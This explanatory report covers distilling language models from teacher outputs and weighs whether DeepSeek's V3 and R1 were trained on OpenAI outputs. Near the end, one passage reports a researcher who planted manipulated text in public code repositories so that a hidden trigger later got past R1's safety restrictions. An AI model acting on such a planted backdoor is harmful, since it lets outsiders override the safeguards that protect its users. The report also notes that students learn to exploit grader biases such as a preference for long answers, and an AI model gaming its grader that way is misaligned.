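A model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, especially on multiple-choice questions, where it can guess. *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022) tested how much this matters on a set of questions about dates. The researchers picked out by hand the traces with sound reasoning and trained some student models on those alone. Students trained on every trace with a correct final answer did 5 to 11% better. The paper attributes this to a trade-off between quality and quantity, because the stricter filter left fewer examples.

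The strongest model isn't always the best teacher either. To build OpenThoughts3, Guha, Marten and colleagues (*OpenThoughts*, 2025) ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments, mostly training the same 7-billion-parameter student on different sets of 31,600 examples. Students trained on traces from QwQ-32B, a smaller Chinese model, scored about two points higher on average across eight tests than students trained on traces from R1, although R1 itself scored higher than QwQ-32B on those tests. Lambert reports that other open projects have had similar trouble switching to the strongest teachers. So a company that collects traces from the best American model can't assume they are the best training data.

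### How filtering works

A program can often check the answer to a maths problem, so a developer can ask for several answers to each problem and discard the wrong ones. In another invented example, a developer has 1,000 problems with known results and samples four answers to each from the teacher.

| Difficulty for the teacher | Problems | Correct answers out of four | Answers that pass the check |
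|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 400 | 4 | 1,600 |
| Medium | 300 | 2 | 600 |
| Hard | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| Beyond the teacher | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 2,400 |

The program rejects 1,600 of the 4,000 answers. If the developer trains on all 2,400 that pass, two thirds of the examples come from easy problems and only 8% from hard ones. Keeping one answer per problem leaves 900 examples, with a better balance between easy and hard. The 100 problems the teacher can't solve add no examples either way, because the filter can only select from the teacher's answers. If each answer runs to 5,000 tokens, all 4,000 answers total 20 million tokens and cost about $44 at R1's launch price. The 900 examples contain 4.5 million of those tokens.

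Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025) describes the same procedure at full scale. Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, ran R1 on its own chips and generated 800,000 answers to 400,000 maths problems. A program found at least one correct answer for 55% of the problems, and the final dataset has about 220,000. The program rejected some answers because the reference answer was missing or in a format it couldn't read. Hugging Face used Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, to recheck some of the rejected answers, and this recovered 28,000 problems.

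Hugging Face then split the data in two. Training on the smaller part, with 94,000 problems, produced a better student model than training on the extra 131,000, probably because many of those were easier.

It's less clear that throwing out wrong answers helps. Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 answers, applied various filters and trained on 31,600 of those that remained. For maths, a model trained on a random half of the answers scored 41.6 on average, compared with 40.0 for one trained on answers that a GPT model had approved and 41.9 for one trained on all 63,200. They dropped answer filtering. But an earlier report on the same project, Bespoke Labs' *Scaling up Open Reasoning with OpenThinker-32B*, found that keeping traces that failed the check can harm performance.

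The later result may be explained by the fact that a long trace with a wrong ending still contains a lot of sound work. Filters also tend to remove the hardest problems, which are often the most useful. Neither explanation would apply to a short factual answer, where the error is most of the content.

### Tasks and cleaned data

A teacher model can also write the questions. The developer might send it a page of a chemistry textbook and ask for exam problems, or send a few sample problems and ask for variations. The developer can also send it existing training text and have it flag duplicates, mark errors or rate the quality. The results can go into any stage of training, such as cleaned text into pretraining, new questions into SFT, and problems with checkable results into RL.

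The choice of questions makes a large difference. Guha and colleagues compared 27 sources of coding questions, with R1 writing all the answers and the same number of examples from each source. The best source gave an average score 17.2 points higher than the worst. Keeping only the coding questions that GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, rated hardest added about six points over a random choice. For maths, keeping the questions to which a model gave the longest answers added about four points.

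But none of this required a leading model, since GPT-4o-mini was far from OpenAI's best. Questions written by people also did about as well as generated ones.

*How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, calls most distillation rather benign because developers spend many tokens refining data they already have. It adds that many different APIs can do this work, though one tends to be best. By August 2026, Lambert thought that getting the prompts was often harder than getting the answers, especially when a prompt needs a carefully built software environment for later reinforcement learning.

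A model that generates training tasks may write a problem with no solution or attach a wrong reference answer. In RL, a wrong reference answer would penalise every correct attempt. The generated problems may also resemble one another. Some researchers have worried that models trained repeatedly on generated text will lose rare facts and styles, an effect they call model collapse. Lambert considers this concern outdated, since developers can avoid the effect by mixing in human data, using several teachers and removing duplicates.

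### Grading the student's attempts

In RL, the student writes the answers and the teacher scores them, with the score used as the reward. The developer sends the teacher the task, the student's attempt and usually a rubric, which is a list of criteria for that task. A rubric for a plain-English summary of a contract might require the names of both parties and the end date, and give further points for clarity.

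According to CNAS, a grader needs little capability to check that 1 + 2 = 3, but must be very capable to judge whether a model has translated an entire codebase into another programming language without breaking any of its connected features. Model graders also cost less than human ones. Lambert estimates that a human judgement costs between $1 and $10 or more, while one from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent.

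According to Lambert, a model's ratings have little noise but a lot of bias, the reverse of human ratings. Scattered human errors partly cancel out over thousands of ratings, but a model that overrates long answers does so every time, so the student learns to write long answers. Models also rate their own text more highly, so a student graded by a rival's model may drift towards that model's style without copying any of its sentences.

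A developer can get this kind of feedback without calling the API during RL. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained a second model, the discriminator, to tell a teacher's answers from the student's. The student earned reward for answers that the discriminator rated as more like the teacher's. The discriminator kept training alongside the student, so the test got harder as the student improved. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) studies a version that scores the student's attempts against rubrics built from the teacher's text.

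Both approaches give the student feedback on its own mistakes, which copying can't do, and need only text from the teacher. But a discriminator rewards resemblance, so it can reward a wrong answer that looks like a good one. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adds that the discriminator's scores depend on which of the student's answers it was trained against, so the developer has to choose those carefully.

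### Why a short output can be worth more than a long one

A student model learns little from each graded attempt. Thinking Machines points out that RL gives the student a fixed amount of information per attempt, however long the attempt is. A score from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits, and it doesn't show where a failed attempt went wrong. A copied trace gives the student information at every token.

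Grading looks much more efficient than copying per token the teacher writes. Most tokens in a copied trace are ones the student would have written anyway, so they hardly change its weights. A score can be a single token, and it applies to the student's own output. Grading also doesn't limit the student to answers the teacher could have produced, since recognising a good solution is often easier than finding one.

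The provider charges for the grader to read each attempt. At R1's launch prices, reading a 5,000-token attempt cost about a quarter as much as writing one. A grader that reasons at length before scoring would use up much of that saving.

A good task is valuable because developers can reuse it. Guha and colleagues collected 16 answers to each question in their final pipeline, and in RL a student can attempt one problem hundreds of times. Thinking Machines trained a student on 5,120 attempts at a single maths problem, and the student then roughly matched its teacher on a maths competition. But that experiment used the teacher's probabilities for every token. With ordinary RL, a student that repeats one problem often memorises the answer, so a developer who only has an API needs many tasks.

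Lambert doubts that rival models matter much as graders. He argues that graders in RL are messy, and that the strongest models cost too much to use this way and wouldn't improve results much. The student also has to generate the attempts itself, which takes most of the computing in RL, according to Interconnects. In some of the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic first attributed to DeepSeek, Claude was asked to grade against rubrics. But Interconnects says it is extremely unlikely that this was done live during an RL run, because the access was spread over so many accounts.

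CNAS takes the threat from grading more seriously, and expects its effect to differ between tasks that take 10,000 tokens and tasks that take 10 million. Neither side offers a measurement. The argument that grading is a threat is strongest for long tasks that no program can check, but R1 was not known for those tasks.

### Copying answers and copying a model

None of the four uses gives the developer the teacher's weights. Training on a teacher's text adjusts the student's own weights to make its answers more like the teacher's, but many different sets of weights can produce the same answers. For example, swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, moves weights to different places in the file but leaves every output the same. A developer therefore can't tell from the outputs which arrangement the teacher has.

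Hinton and colleagues thought of a model's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, separate from any particular set of weights, so a small network could learn it from a large one. In their digit experiment, the teacher had 1,200 units in each hidden layer and the student had 800, so the teacher's weights would not have fitted in the student.

A student model learns to imitate the teacher only on the kinds of questions the developer asked. A million maths answers teach it very little about how the teacher would handle Portuguese tax law, so the student's answers on that subject will depend on its own pretraining. Toner told the Senate that distillation cannot be used to steal a whole model and works only as part of a larger training process. The developer must already have a base model and the chips to train it.

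Someone who stole the weights would have the model's whole mapping from inputs to outputs. They could also compute the probability the model assigns to any token in any text, and so train a student model with the full distillation loss, which an API customer can't compute.

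## Whether DeepSeek-V3 and R1 were trained on OpenAI outputs

DeepSeek has not published the text it trained its models on, but it described the training in its V3 report in December 2024 and its R1 preprint in January 2025. In September 2025, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), with a long supplement that describes the data.

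All of these descriptions come from DeepSeek, and outsiders can't check most of them. But they are detailed enough to show where OpenAI's text could have entered the training and what effect it could have had there.

### V3's pretraining text

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining text in a few sentences. It says DeepSeek raised the share of mathematics and code compared with the company's previous model, V2, added more languages and cut redundant text, but it names no sources. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, which scores the company on disclosure, found no information about how DeepSeek acquires data, and noted that someone had asked on GitHub for the name of its web crawler and got no reply.

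DeepSeek was more forthcoming in the *Nature* supplement, where it wrote that it had trained V3's base model only on "plain web pages and e-books", with no synthetic data (model-generated text). But it added that some of the web pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so the base model may have picked up knowledge from those models indirectly.

By DeepSeek's own account, V3's training data included text from OpenAI's models. People had been posting ChatGPT's answers online for two years by then, and some had uploaded whole datasets of them, so DeepSeek could have collected this text without an OpenAI account. DeepSeek didn't estimate the share, but even a tiny one would be a lot of text. If 0.03% of V3's pretraining tokens came from OpenAI's models, that would be about 4.4 billion tokens, slightly more than the total in all the examples DeepSeek later used for R1's main round of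 supervised fine-tuning.

DeepSeek also wrote that it "did not intentionally include synthetic data generated by OpenAI" in the cooldown, the final phase of pretraining, and that all the text in that phase came from web crawling. Developers usually make smaller adjustments to the weights during the cooldown, and many save their best data for it. In V3's case, the adjustments for the last 167 billion tokens were about a thirtieth of their peak size. A company that wanted a few billion tokens of ChatGPT output to have a large effect on its base model might well put them here. The word "intentionally" allows for web pages that quote ChatGPT, which no crawler could fully exclude.

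### V3's post-training

DeepSeek's account of V3's supervised fine-tuning, which used 1.5 million examples, has a bigger gap. For maths, code and logic, DeepSeek first trained an expert model for each domain. It gave the expert two examples for every problem, one pairing the problem with its "original response" and the other pairing it with a response from an internal R1 model and an instruction to reflect and check. After a round of reinforcement learning, the expert wrote answers that combined both styles, and DeepSeek kept the good ones to train V3.

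The researchers never explained who or what wrote the original responses. They may have come from people, an older DeepSeek model or GPT-4o. For writing, role-play and simple questions, DeepSeek's older V2.5 model wrote the answers and people checked them. If V2.5 had itself trained on OpenAI's output, some of that influence would have passed indirectly to V3.

V3's scores make it unlikely that it learned maths from GPT-4o. On the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students, V3 scored 39.2% and GPT-4o 9.3%. A model can outperform the one that produced its training data, but rarely by copying answers from a model that fails nine problems in ten. DeepSeek also had a better source in-house. Training V2.5 on data from expert models based on an internal R1 model raised its score on a set of 500 maths problems from 74.6% to 83.2%, although DeepSeek didn't describe how it had trained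 the internal R1 model.

DeepSeek could also have used OpenAI's models to grade its models' answers. DeepSeek wrote that it checked answers with programs where it could, used a reward model built from V3's own supervised fine-tuning checkpoints elsewhere, and had V3 vote on open-ended questions. On RewardBench, a test of how well models judge answers, V3 scored 87.0 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 86.7. DeepSeek therefore had little reason to pay for OpenAI's judgement once V3 existed, though it had more reason before then.

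The same report confirms that DeepSeek sent requests to American APIs. DeepSeek's researchers tested closed models that way and used GPT-4 Turbo to compare answers on two benchmarks. Some of the traffic OpenAI saw may therefore have been ordinary testing and grading, since a round of benchmarks probably takes tens of thousands of requests. Evaluation would not explain the requests to filter or transform training data that OpenAI also reported.

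### R1-Zero learned without example answers

DeepSeek's best evidence is a model called R1-Zero. The researchers trained V3's base model with reinforcement learning (RL), without supervised fine-tuning first. They used a short template to prompt the model to write out its reasoning and then its answer. A program could check the answers to most of the problems. For DeepSeek's reasoning RL, the supplement lists 26,000 maths problems, 17,000 code problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles.

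The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares the model with itself. The model makes $G$ attempts at each problem, and a program gives attempt $i$ a reward $r_i$, which for maths is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The attempt's advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If the model makes eight attempts and two are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Two other parts of the method keep the updates small and stop the model from drifting too far from a reference copy, and no part of the method uses another model's reasoning.

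During training, R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0% according to the January preprint, or to 77.9% according to Guo and colleagues. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and at one point it suddenly began writing "wait" much more often as it rechecked its work.

OpenAI's text could still have helped through the base model. If every attempt at a problem fails, all the rewards are the same and the model learns nothing, so RL can only build on what the base model already sometimes gets right. DeepSeek acknowledged that V3's base model had seen a lot of worked reasoning during pretraining. In DeepSeek's early experiments, RL on a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter model brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, which showed how much the starting point matters.

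To address this, the researchers reported a control test on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI previewed o1, so it could not have trained on o1's outputs. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME and 18.1% on the 2025 contest, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. The test rules out o1 as a source of that model's training data, but not GPT-4, whose worked solutions were already widespread on the web. The model's 22.3% was also far below the 77.9% that DeepSeek-R1-Zero scored on the 2024 AIME.

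R1-Zero's weights are public, so anyone can confirm that the model reasons as DeepSeek described. No one can prove from the weights that DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but other labs can try the training method. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who refereed the *Nature* paper, thinks their attempts show that the method probably works well enough without OpenAI's examples, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

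### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, and the model did poorly on anything except problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek built R1 in four more stages, at a training cost of $294,000 on top of V3's. The table shows the scores after each stage, from Guo and colleagues. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a GPT-4 model to judge general answers.

| Model | Training | Where OpenAI text could have entered | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench (code) | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
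|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3's base model | Pretraining | Web pages | 15.6 | not given | not given |
| R1-Zero | RL on the base model | Problems and reference answers | 77.9 | 50.0 | 24.7 |
| R1 Dev1 | SFT of the base model on thousands of examples | An unnamed model that rewrote examples | 59.0 | 57.5 | 50.1 |
| R1 Dev2 | RL on reasoning problems | Problems and reference answers | 74.0 | 63.5 | 55.8 |
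| R1 Dev3 | SFT of the base model on 800,000 examples | Examples reused from V3 | 78.1 | 64.6 | 62.1 |
| R1 | RL on reasoning and general requests | Data behind the reward models | 79.8 | 65.9 | 87.6 |

The stage that produced Dev1, which DeepSeek calls the cold start, deserves the most suspicion. Training the base model on a few thousand examples raised its AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0% without any RL, so whoever wrote the reasoning in those examples passed on a great deal of ability. Dev1 scores 19 points below R1-Zero, but this isn't a setback, because Dev1 was trained from the base model rather than from R1-Zero.

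DeepSeek has given two explanations of where the examples came from. The *DeepSeek-R1* preprint lists several approaches the researchers had explored, including "directly prompting models to generate detailed answers with reflection and verification", but doesn't name the models. *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026) cites the preprint for a claim that DeepSeek had probably used a few accounts to create a few thousand samples. The number of samples is consistent with the preprint, but the preprint doesn't mention the accounts.

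According to the fuller account in the supplement, R1-Zero generated several attempts at each of thousands of problems, a program kept the readable ones with correct answers, and V3 tidied up the reasoning and wrote a summary. Human annotators also rewrote some traces in a more conversational style, and the researchers gave these to "an LLM" as examples for rewriting more of them. People then checked the results. The supplement doesn't name this LLM, which is odd because it names V3 and V2.5 in the same few pages. It may well have been V3. If it was GPT-4o, OpenAI's model influenced R1's style, but the reasoning had already come from R1-Zero.

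DeepSeek also had little to gain from replacing R1-Zero's reasoning traces with another model's. GPT-4o scores 9.3% on the AIME math contest, so it could not have written traces that raise a student model to 59%. OpenAI's o1 could have, but OpenAI hid its traces. R1-Zero was nearly as good as o1 at AIME, and DeepSeek could read its full traces without paying API fees.

For Dev3, DeepSeek went back to the base model again and trained it on 804,745 examples. About 627,000 were reasoning problems that the Dev2 model had answered and a program or V3 had checked. The other 178,000 covered writing, factual questions, translation and "self-cognition", which teaches a model what to say about itself. These made up 22% of the examples but only about 6% of the tokens, because they were short. Some of them came from V3's SFT data, so any OpenAI output among the reused examples would have reached R1 too.

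The last stage of training raised R1's score on AlpacaEval, which uses GPT-4 as the judge, from 62.1 to 87.6. A model trained on OpenAI's preferences would probably do well with that judge, so one would expect such a jump if OpenAI's models had done the grading in training, but also from any successful training in helpfulness. DeepSeek says that V3 made the comparisons used to train the reward model for helpfulness.

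### What DeepSeek told the *Nature* referees

According to *Nature*'s own news story, reprinted in Scientific American, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that R1's base model was trained on the web, so it would have absorbed any AI-generated text already there.

This denial covers only reasoning examples. It doesn't cover short answers, or the use of OpenAI's models to grade attempts and clean data, which is much of what OpenAI had alleged to the House committee five months earlier. The supplement's statement about synthetic data covers only pretraining. DeepSeek's public denials therefore don't rule out that GPT-4o wrote some of V3's "original responses".

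Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Tunstall said he couldn't be completely sure. Both comments are fair. A referee can ask questions and judge whether a recipe is plausible, but the paper didn't include its training data. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, which introduces a critical commentary on the *Nature* article, faults the article for being opaque on this point. OpenAI hasn't published its evidence either, and the University of Michigan's *Unpacking DeepSeek* noted early on that this makes it hard to tell how strong the accusation is.

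### Could R1 have copied o1's hidden reasoning?

*DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* notes that R1 displays its reasoning steps, while o1 hid its own. People who doubt the allegation often point to this difference, since DeepSeek could not have trained on text that never left OpenAI's servers. This is a good argument against the idea that R1 is a bulk copy of o1, because R1's maths examples average about 6,100 tokens each and its code examples about 7,400, and o1 normally returned nothing like that to customers.

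It works less well against a small leak of the kind OpenAI reported to the House committee. If DeepSeek employees extracted even a few thousand full traces, they had enough for a cold start, and Dev1's score shows how much a cold start can do. OpenAI has not said how many traces got out or whether they came from o1.

Customers could still get o1's final answers and summaries, and could use it as a grader, but this explains less about R1 than about V3. A final answer from o1 can serve as the reference answer in RL, but this helps only when nobody has published the solution. DeepSeek's maths problems came from exams and competitions, whose solutions are usually published. A summary could help a developer work backwards from the answer to write a plausible reasoning trace, but R1-Zero was already producing real traces.

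The preprint also says that its scores for the December version of o1 came from OpenAI's own reports because OpenAI's API was hard to reach from mainland China. This is very weak evidence either way about whether DeepSeek used the API, because a company with secret accounts would write the same thing as one with no access.

### The dates in the US advisory

The NSA, CISA and FBI listed twelve American models as sources for V3 and R1, but most of the twelve did not exist when DeepSeek released the original versions of V3 and R1 in December 2024 and January 2025.

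| Model as the agencies list it | Public release | Could it have fed the original V3 or R1? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes |
| GPT-4 Mini | July 2024 if this is GPT-4o mini, April 2025 if it is GPT-4.1 mini | Unclear |
| GPT-4 Nano | April 2025, if this is GPT-4.1 nano | No |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Flash Preview | Spring 2025 | No |
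| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No |

The most likely explanation is that the agencies used the names loosely for whole families of models. DeepSeek released an updated V3 in March 2025 (*Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models*, 2025), an updated R1 in May and V3.1 in August. It could have trained the May version of R1 on outputs from Claude 3.7. It could have used outputs from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 for V3.1 at the earliest, and from Claude Sonnet 4.5 only for a later model. The agencies' time window doesn't fit either, because it ends in mid-2025, before GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out.

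Of the models on the list, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps GPT-4o mini could have been used for the original releases. None of them is a reasoning model, so the list fits an accusation that DeepSeek used OpenAI's models for ordinary answers, grading or data cleaning, but it includes no source for R1's long reasoning. The agencies may have left out evidence about late 2024, but the list is a poor guide to what went into V3 and R1 because it mixes models from 2023 with models from September 2025.

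### When V3 called itself ChatGPT

Outsiders can't see the training data, so they have tried to infer what was in it from what the models write. The best-known case is from V3's first days, when TechCrunch reported on 27 December 2024 that V3 often identified itself as ChatGPT, including in five of eight answers in one informal test. With only eight answers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 91%, but many other users saw the same thing, so the behaviour isn't in doubt.

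Mahmood presented this to Congress as a sign of how much DeepSeek had distilled. Whether it is depends on how often a model would do the same without any distillation, and a likelihood ratio makes the comparison explicit:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(E \mid D)}{P(E \mid W)}$$

$E$ is the observation that V3 calls itself ChatGPT. The two hypotheses are $D$, that DeepSeek deliberately trained on output it had collected through the API, and $W$, that all the OpenAI text in V3's training data came from web pages. To get the odds of $D$ against $W$ after the observation, we multiply the odds before it by the ratio $P(E \mid D)/P(E \mid W)$. The table below uses invented probabilities and even starting odds.

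| Situation | $P(E \mid D)$ | $P(E \mid W)$ | LR | Probability of $D$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly any ChatGPT text on the web | 80% | 2% | 40 | 98% |
| A lot of ChatGPT text on the web | 80% | 50% | 1.6 | 62% |
| The same, but a company that distils also drills its model on its own name | 40% | 50% | 0.8 | 44% |

In 2021, a model's claim to be a rival's product would have been close to proof that it was trained on that product's outputs. Such a claim was weaker evidence by late 2024, because web training data then included many pages in which an AI assistant introduces itself as ChatGPT, and a model could learn to introduce itself the same way. Google's Gemini at one point told users writing in Chinese that it was Baidu's chatbot, and hardly anyone concluded that Google had distilled Baidu's model.

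Developers can also train away a model's confusion about its identity (last row of the table), as DeepSeek's "self-cognition" examples for R1 were presumably meant to do. A model's answer therefore depends partly on how carefully its developer did this. A company that deliberately trained on OpenAI outputs but was careful about this step would look less suspicious than a careless one that had only crawled the web.

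### Style and similarity tests

In March 2025 Copyleaks, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported that R1's writing resembled OpenAI's. Its researchers trained three classifiers to tell whether a text came from the Claude, Gemini, Llama or OpenAI family of models. They attributed a text to a family only when all three classifiers agreed. The classifiers made very few mistakes on texts from those four families and assigned about 74% of R1's texts to OpenAI.

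The 74% is the share of DeepSeek's texts that were classified as more like OpenAI's than like those of the other three model families. People have misread it as the probability that DeepSeek copied OpenAI, or as the share of R1's training data that came from OpenAI. The classifiers weren't trained on any DeepSeek text, so their low error rate on the models they were trained on doesn't carry over to DeepSeek's.

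The result shows a real resemblance, since the classifiers could have disagreed and left R1's texts unassigned, as they did with over 99% of the texts by Microsoft's phi-4. Microsoft had trained phi-4 largely on synthetic data and described GPT-4o as its teacher, but Copyleaks took the disagreement as a sign that Microsoft had trained it independently. If the classifiers can miss a model with an acknowledged OpenAI teacher, resemblance in style is a poor measure of distillation.

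R1 could also have picked up the style without any API output. DeepSeek trained V3's base model on web pages that contained OpenAI's answers, then used V3 to rewrite the cold-start examples and to write others. V3 could have learned ChatGPT's phrasing from those pages and passed it on to R1. This possibility raises $P(E \mid W)$, as it does for the identity test.

*Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) turned both ideas into scores. Its Response Similarity Evaluation measures how closely a model's answers match those of a reference model. Its Identity Consistency Evaluation uses automatically generated adversarial prompts to get a model to contradict itself about who made it. Prompts that work go into the next round. The strict version of the identity score counts an answer only if the model falsely claims to be another known model and the prompt didn't name one. V3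 was among the models with the most suspicious answers about identity.

The strict score removes one obvious error, since a prompt mentioning Claude may produce an answer mentioning Claude, but it can't remove contamination from the web. The paper also found higher degrees of distillation in base models than in the versions developers had trained further. If the scores mainly reflected API output used in post-training, base models should score lower, because they haven't been through post-training yet. One would expect them to score higher if the scores reflected web text that later training covers up. The similarity score is also unreliable because two good models asked the same factual question should give similar answers, whatever they trained on.

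Multiplying the likelihood ratios from all these tests would also be a mistake, because the tests aren't independent. If V3 absorbed a lot of ChatGPT text from the web, it will tend to call itself ChatGPT, sound like ChatGPT and give similar answers, so the second and third tests add little to the first.

OpenAI reported a match in phrasing to the House committee. If the match was with o1's hidden traces, contamination from web pages would be a weak explanation, because web pages could not have contained those traces. Some of the resemblance could still come from reinforcement learning, since two models rewarded for correct answers may both learn to stop and check their work.

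Planted text would be stronger evidence. Mahmood describes a researcher who put manipulated text into public code repositories in the hope that AI companies would train on it. DeepSeek's crawler collected it, and the researcher could then use a hidden trigger to get past R1's safety restrictions. This confirms that text from the public web can affect R1's behaviour. A provider could use a similar method to test for distillation by giving an odd, harmless phrase only to accounts it suspected. If the phrase later turned up in a rival's model, $P(E \mid W)$ would be close to zero and the likelihood ratio very large. Nobody has published a result like that for V3 or R1.

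### Verdict on V3

V3 trained on text from OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek has acknowledged that web pages in its pretraining data contained such text. It is also more likely than not that DeepSeek used output it collected through OpenAI's API, most plausibly in SFT or to clean and filter data. OpenAI, which held the logs, reported requests of that kind. Microsoft noticed suspicious traffic in the months before V3's release, and DeepSeek has never explained where the "original responses" came from. The evidence for API use is mostly OpenAI's word, and tests on V3's own writing add almost no support. GPT-4o's answers can't account for V3's strength in maths.

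### Verdict on R1

R1 probably did not get its reasoning ability by copying OpenAI's. R1-Zero reached about the same AIME score through RL alone, the method has worked for other labs, and it gave DeepSeek full reasoning traces, which OpenAI did not offer. Some OpenAI influence on R1 is close to certain, because R1 uses V3's base model and some of V3's SFT examples. The cold-start data could also include a small number of traces extracted from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek could largely settle that question by releasing the few thousand cold-start examples and naming the model that rewrote them.

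## How much capability a student model gains from a teacher's answers

DeepSeek probably trained V3 on some output from OpenAI's API, but the effect could have been anything from a change of tone to a large jump in ability. Nobody has retrained V3 without that output to measure the difference. However, researchers have trained smaller student models on teachers' answers and tested them before and after.

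The students in these experiments start from very different levels, so it helps to work out what share of the gap between student and teacher the training closed:

$$G = \frac{s_{\text{after}} - s_{\text{before}}}{t - s_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $s$ is the student's score on a test and $t$ is the teacher's. $G$ is 0% if the student's score didn't change and 100% if it rose to match the teacher's. A student can match its teacher on a maths contest without learning anything about tax law, so each value of $G$ applies to only one test.

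### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. They didn't need the API, because people had posted tens of thousands of ChatGPT conversations online.

In a blind comparison on 255 new prompts, crowd workers rated about 70% of the best students' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests with right and wrong answers, the students barely improved and sometimes got worse. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions on which ChatGPT scored 31.

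| Student | Before training | After broad ChatGPT conversations | After ChatGPT answers to similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

The last column shows the results of training on only about 6,000 examples, which ChatGPT wrote in the style of the test. This training closed 64% of the gap for the larger student, while training on the much bigger set of general conversations widened it. Format probably explains part of this difference, since a chatty answer can fail a test that requires an exact match. But training on the general conversations didn't raise scores on coding or on a broad multiple-choice exam either.

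The students did learn ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA also used one 13% of the time before training on ChatGPT's answers and 81% of the time afterward. A second answer from ChatGPT used a list only slightly more often, at 83%. The students also sounded authoritative in 98% of their answers, which helps explain why the crowd workers missed their mistakes.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to draw on that knowledge. Moving to a larger base model helped much more than adding ChatGPT text. They advised open-source developers to build better base models.

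### What reasoning traces changed

Two months after OpenAI previewed o1, *O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) described two easily confused experiments at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. In one, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-72B, an Alibaba maths model, on tens of thousands of long solutions. OpenAI hid the raw reasoning, so, according to *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), the researchers prompted o1-mini, a smaller model in the series, to expand its summaries into full traces.

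The student then solved 13 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME. The paper's title claims "surpassing O1-preview", which solved 12, but o1-mini solved 21. A model that solves about half of 30 problems has a standard error of around 9 percentage points, or nearly three problems, so a lead of one problem is well within the noise. Huang and colleagues' results table gives no score for the student before training, so it's impossible to calculate the gain.

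Reuters described the other experiment in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). The researchers picked about 5,000 of o1's maths answers, had GPT-4o mini translate them into Chinese, and trained the general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on the resulting 10,750 examples. The model's score on one set of general requests rose from 77.2 to 87.2. Its accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, stayed at about 10%, and on a Chinese factual test it fell from 69.1% to 62.7%. This looks a lot like the 2023 result, in that the model's answers were rated higher but its factual knowledge did not improve.

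*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang et al., 2025) showed a large gain in ability from very little data. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was trained on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and its AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. The training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. Adding the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop made it reason for longer and raised its score to 56.7%, close to the teacher's 60.0%.

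Only 53.6% of the 1,000 traces ended in a correct answer, so the student apparently learned how to work through problems more than it learned solutions. Muennighoff and colleagues think the ability came from pretraining and the traces merely activated it. Gudibande and colleagues held almost the same theory but got the opposite result, probably because base models had much more ability to activate by late 2024 and the newer traces showed the reasoning steps.

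The figure of 1,000 somewhat understates how much teacher output the method needs. The researchers first generated traces for about 59,000 questions, then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet grade two smaller models' attempts at most of them to find and drop the easy ones. Training on 1,000 random examples gave only 36.7% on AIME. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, which was not measurably better than training on the selected 1,000.

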